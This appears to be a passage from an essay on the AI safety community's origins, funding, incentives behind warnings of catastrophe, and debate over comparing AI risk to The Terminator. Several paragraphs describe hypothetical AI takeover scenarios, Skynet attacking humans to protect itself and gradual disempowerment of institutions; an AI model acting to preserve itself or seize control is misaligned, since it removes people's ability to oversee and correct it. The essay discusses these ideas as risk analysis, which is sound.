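Safety researchers' priorities also have a history. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes how a community formed from the early 2000s around several connected ideas, including the study of existential risk; effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reason to try to find ways to do the most good; and longtermism, the view that protecting the distant future is a moral priority.

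Ahmed and colleagues call the result an epistemic community, a group that shares values and methods of producing knowledge. They examine how it runs web forums and careers advice, forecasts AI progress, publishes research papers, and holds competitions with prizes. To show how these activities fit together, they imagine a computer science student who wants to behave ethically. She joins a student group that reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, and chooses a career in reducing the risks from AI. She then builds language models at a technology company and spends her free time reading safety papers posted on the same forums, so her friends, reading and job all reinforce the same concerns.

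Philanthropy helped the community grow quickly. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, part of the charitable arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, committed large sums to effective altruist and longtermist projects. The exchange went bankrupt and the fund dissolved, but the community survived, and governments on both sides of the Atlantic had begun to consult it.

This background largely explains why the community puts alignment first. Effective altruists look for problems that are large and neglected, as the control of very capable AI was for many years. Longtermism adds a concern for people who don't yet exist. If humanity could otherwise last for thousands of generations, extinction would prevent all of those future lives as well as end the present ones, so even a small chance of it can outweigh a certain but recoverable harm such as fraud. Someone who gives less weight to future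 people could accept every factual claim about misalignment and still put fraud first.

The same priorities affect what counts as safety. If AI safety meant any work that prevents harm from AI, it would include making hiring software fairer. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that this definition conflicts with how people in the field talk about it, since they tend to describe their aim as preventing catastrophe from future systems. Researchers who study present harms usually call their field AI ethics, and many people see the two fields as opponents.

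The AI safety community's ideas also spread slowly because it grew up largely outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that the community built its own intellectual ecosystem, and so avoided academia's baggage but perhaps lost some of academia's strengths. This probably made its concepts less widely known. People developed concepts such as instrumental convergence in books, essays and forum posts, and most respondents to Field's survey barely knew what instrumental convergence was.

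The history of a belief does not settle whether it is true. Wiener worried about machines escaping human control some forty years before this community existed, and Hinton and Bengio, who share the concern, made their names in mainstream AI research. But many of the people warning about AI risk read the same books and took money from the same donors, so an outsider can fairly ask how many independent opinions she is hearing.

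### Who gains from talk of doom?

Some critics say that warnings of catastrophe serve the people who issue them. In their view, a product that could end the world sounds powerful and therefore valuable, and a company that describes the main danger as a difficult technical problem makes itself the obvious place to solve it. Alarm also brings the safety community donations, jobs and the attention of politicians, they argue.

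Anthropic is the natural test case because it belongs to both groups. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that the company's seven founders left OpenAI in 2021 mainly because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and many were effective altruists. When the company went public in November 2026, its prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning evidently did not deter investors, who valued the company at about $1.76 trillion by the end of the first day of trading, though the figure has since fallen to nearer $1 trillion.

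But risk warnings in a prospectus are weak evidence of marketing, because American law requires companies to tell investors about serious risks, and a company that leaves one out may face lawsuits. Anthropic's spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants to start a race to the top by showing that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially.

The stronger reply is that many people who give the warning gain nothing from Anthropic's success and want to stop it. On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside the company's headquarters demanded a ban on letting AI systems build more powerful ones by themselves. One was Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September over safety. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed",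 which is hard to read as advertising. Adler co-founded an organisation that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, so he has interests too, but they differ from Anthropic's.

Companies that want fewer rules, on the other hand, benefit when people think fears about AI are childish. In *Domination*, Butterick quotes a US congressman who argued for light regulation on the grounds that AI's possible harms "do not include an army of evil robots". The film image helped his argument because it was easy to dismiss.

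Self-interest can explain who talks about extinction and how forcefully, but it does little to explain why people imagine AI as malicious. No company benefits when customers think its product hates them, and the safety community has spent years arguing against that idea. Hoes and Gilardi tested the related complaint that warnings of extinction distract people from present harms, and found no consistent support for it.

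### Does *The Terminator* mislead or help?

Safety advocates disagree about whether to fight the film image or use it, though they have usually fought it. The journalist Kelsey Piper, who often writes about AI risk, told Yglesias on a podcast in 2021 that science fiction about robots that deeply loathe humanity had damaged the cause, because people who picture such robots find the whole subject ridiculous. In a 2018 interview, Yudkowsky said that everyone in the debate was annoyed with journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article. His interviewer, Sam Harris, called the fear of spontaneously malicious machines a cartoon.

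skluug replied in March 2022 that this gets the films wrong, because Skynet attacks to protect itself, which is instrumental convergence and not hatred. The basic worry has only two parts, that AI may become more powerful than people and that it may not share their goals, and the films contain both. Denying the resemblance is also bad tactics, in skluug's view. A speaker who says that the danger is nothing like *The Terminator*, and then describes machines that might kill everyone, will leave the audience confused or suspicious.

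Yglesias took up the argument a month later. He says that most people will never read *Superintelligence*, which he admits skimming, but many have seen the Terminator films. He also thinks the films are right about politics. In the second film, the heroes blow up the company that is developing Skynet. In the third, they learn that this only delayed Skynet, because rival armed forces still want such systems. He is also encouraged that the films so irritate AI researchers who think the danger is imaginary.

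That last argument is weak, since a comparison can irritate people because it is misleading. But he and skluug are right about the plots, and Piper's description fits *The Matrix* better. Yglesias has partly conceded the other side's case about what audiences take from the comparison. If most people remember only a gunman in a leather jacket, mentioning *The Terminator* will make them think of the gunman. In the conversation he suggests for a safety researcher at a party, the researcher agrees that the work is about something like the Terminator, then immediately has to explain that it doesn't involve androids or shotguns.

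The comparison can also mislead people who remember the plot perfectly. In the films, the war is sudden and people can win it. In what researchers call gradual disempowerment, companies and governments hand over one decision after another to AI until institutions no longer serve human interests. There is no sudden attack, so someone watching for Skynet could miss it. Jedlička thinks people would resist more than they do in these gradual scenarios, but they would first have to recognise the danger.

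The best precedent for using films to draw attention to a risk is the pair about objects from space. The philosopher Toby Ord, in a podcast that skluug quotes, says they attracted wide attention just as work on detecting asteroids was winning lasting political support. But people had also watched a real comet hit Jupiter on the news, so the films were not the only influence. The films also gave audiences a roughly correct idea of the problem, a large rock heading for Earth.

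Yglesias was not sure that wide public awareness of AI risk mattered much. Jedlička gives a reason to think it does, using the example of a bank run. If enough customers believe a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Beliefs about AI, accurate or not, could similarly affect which laws people support and which systems they agree to use.
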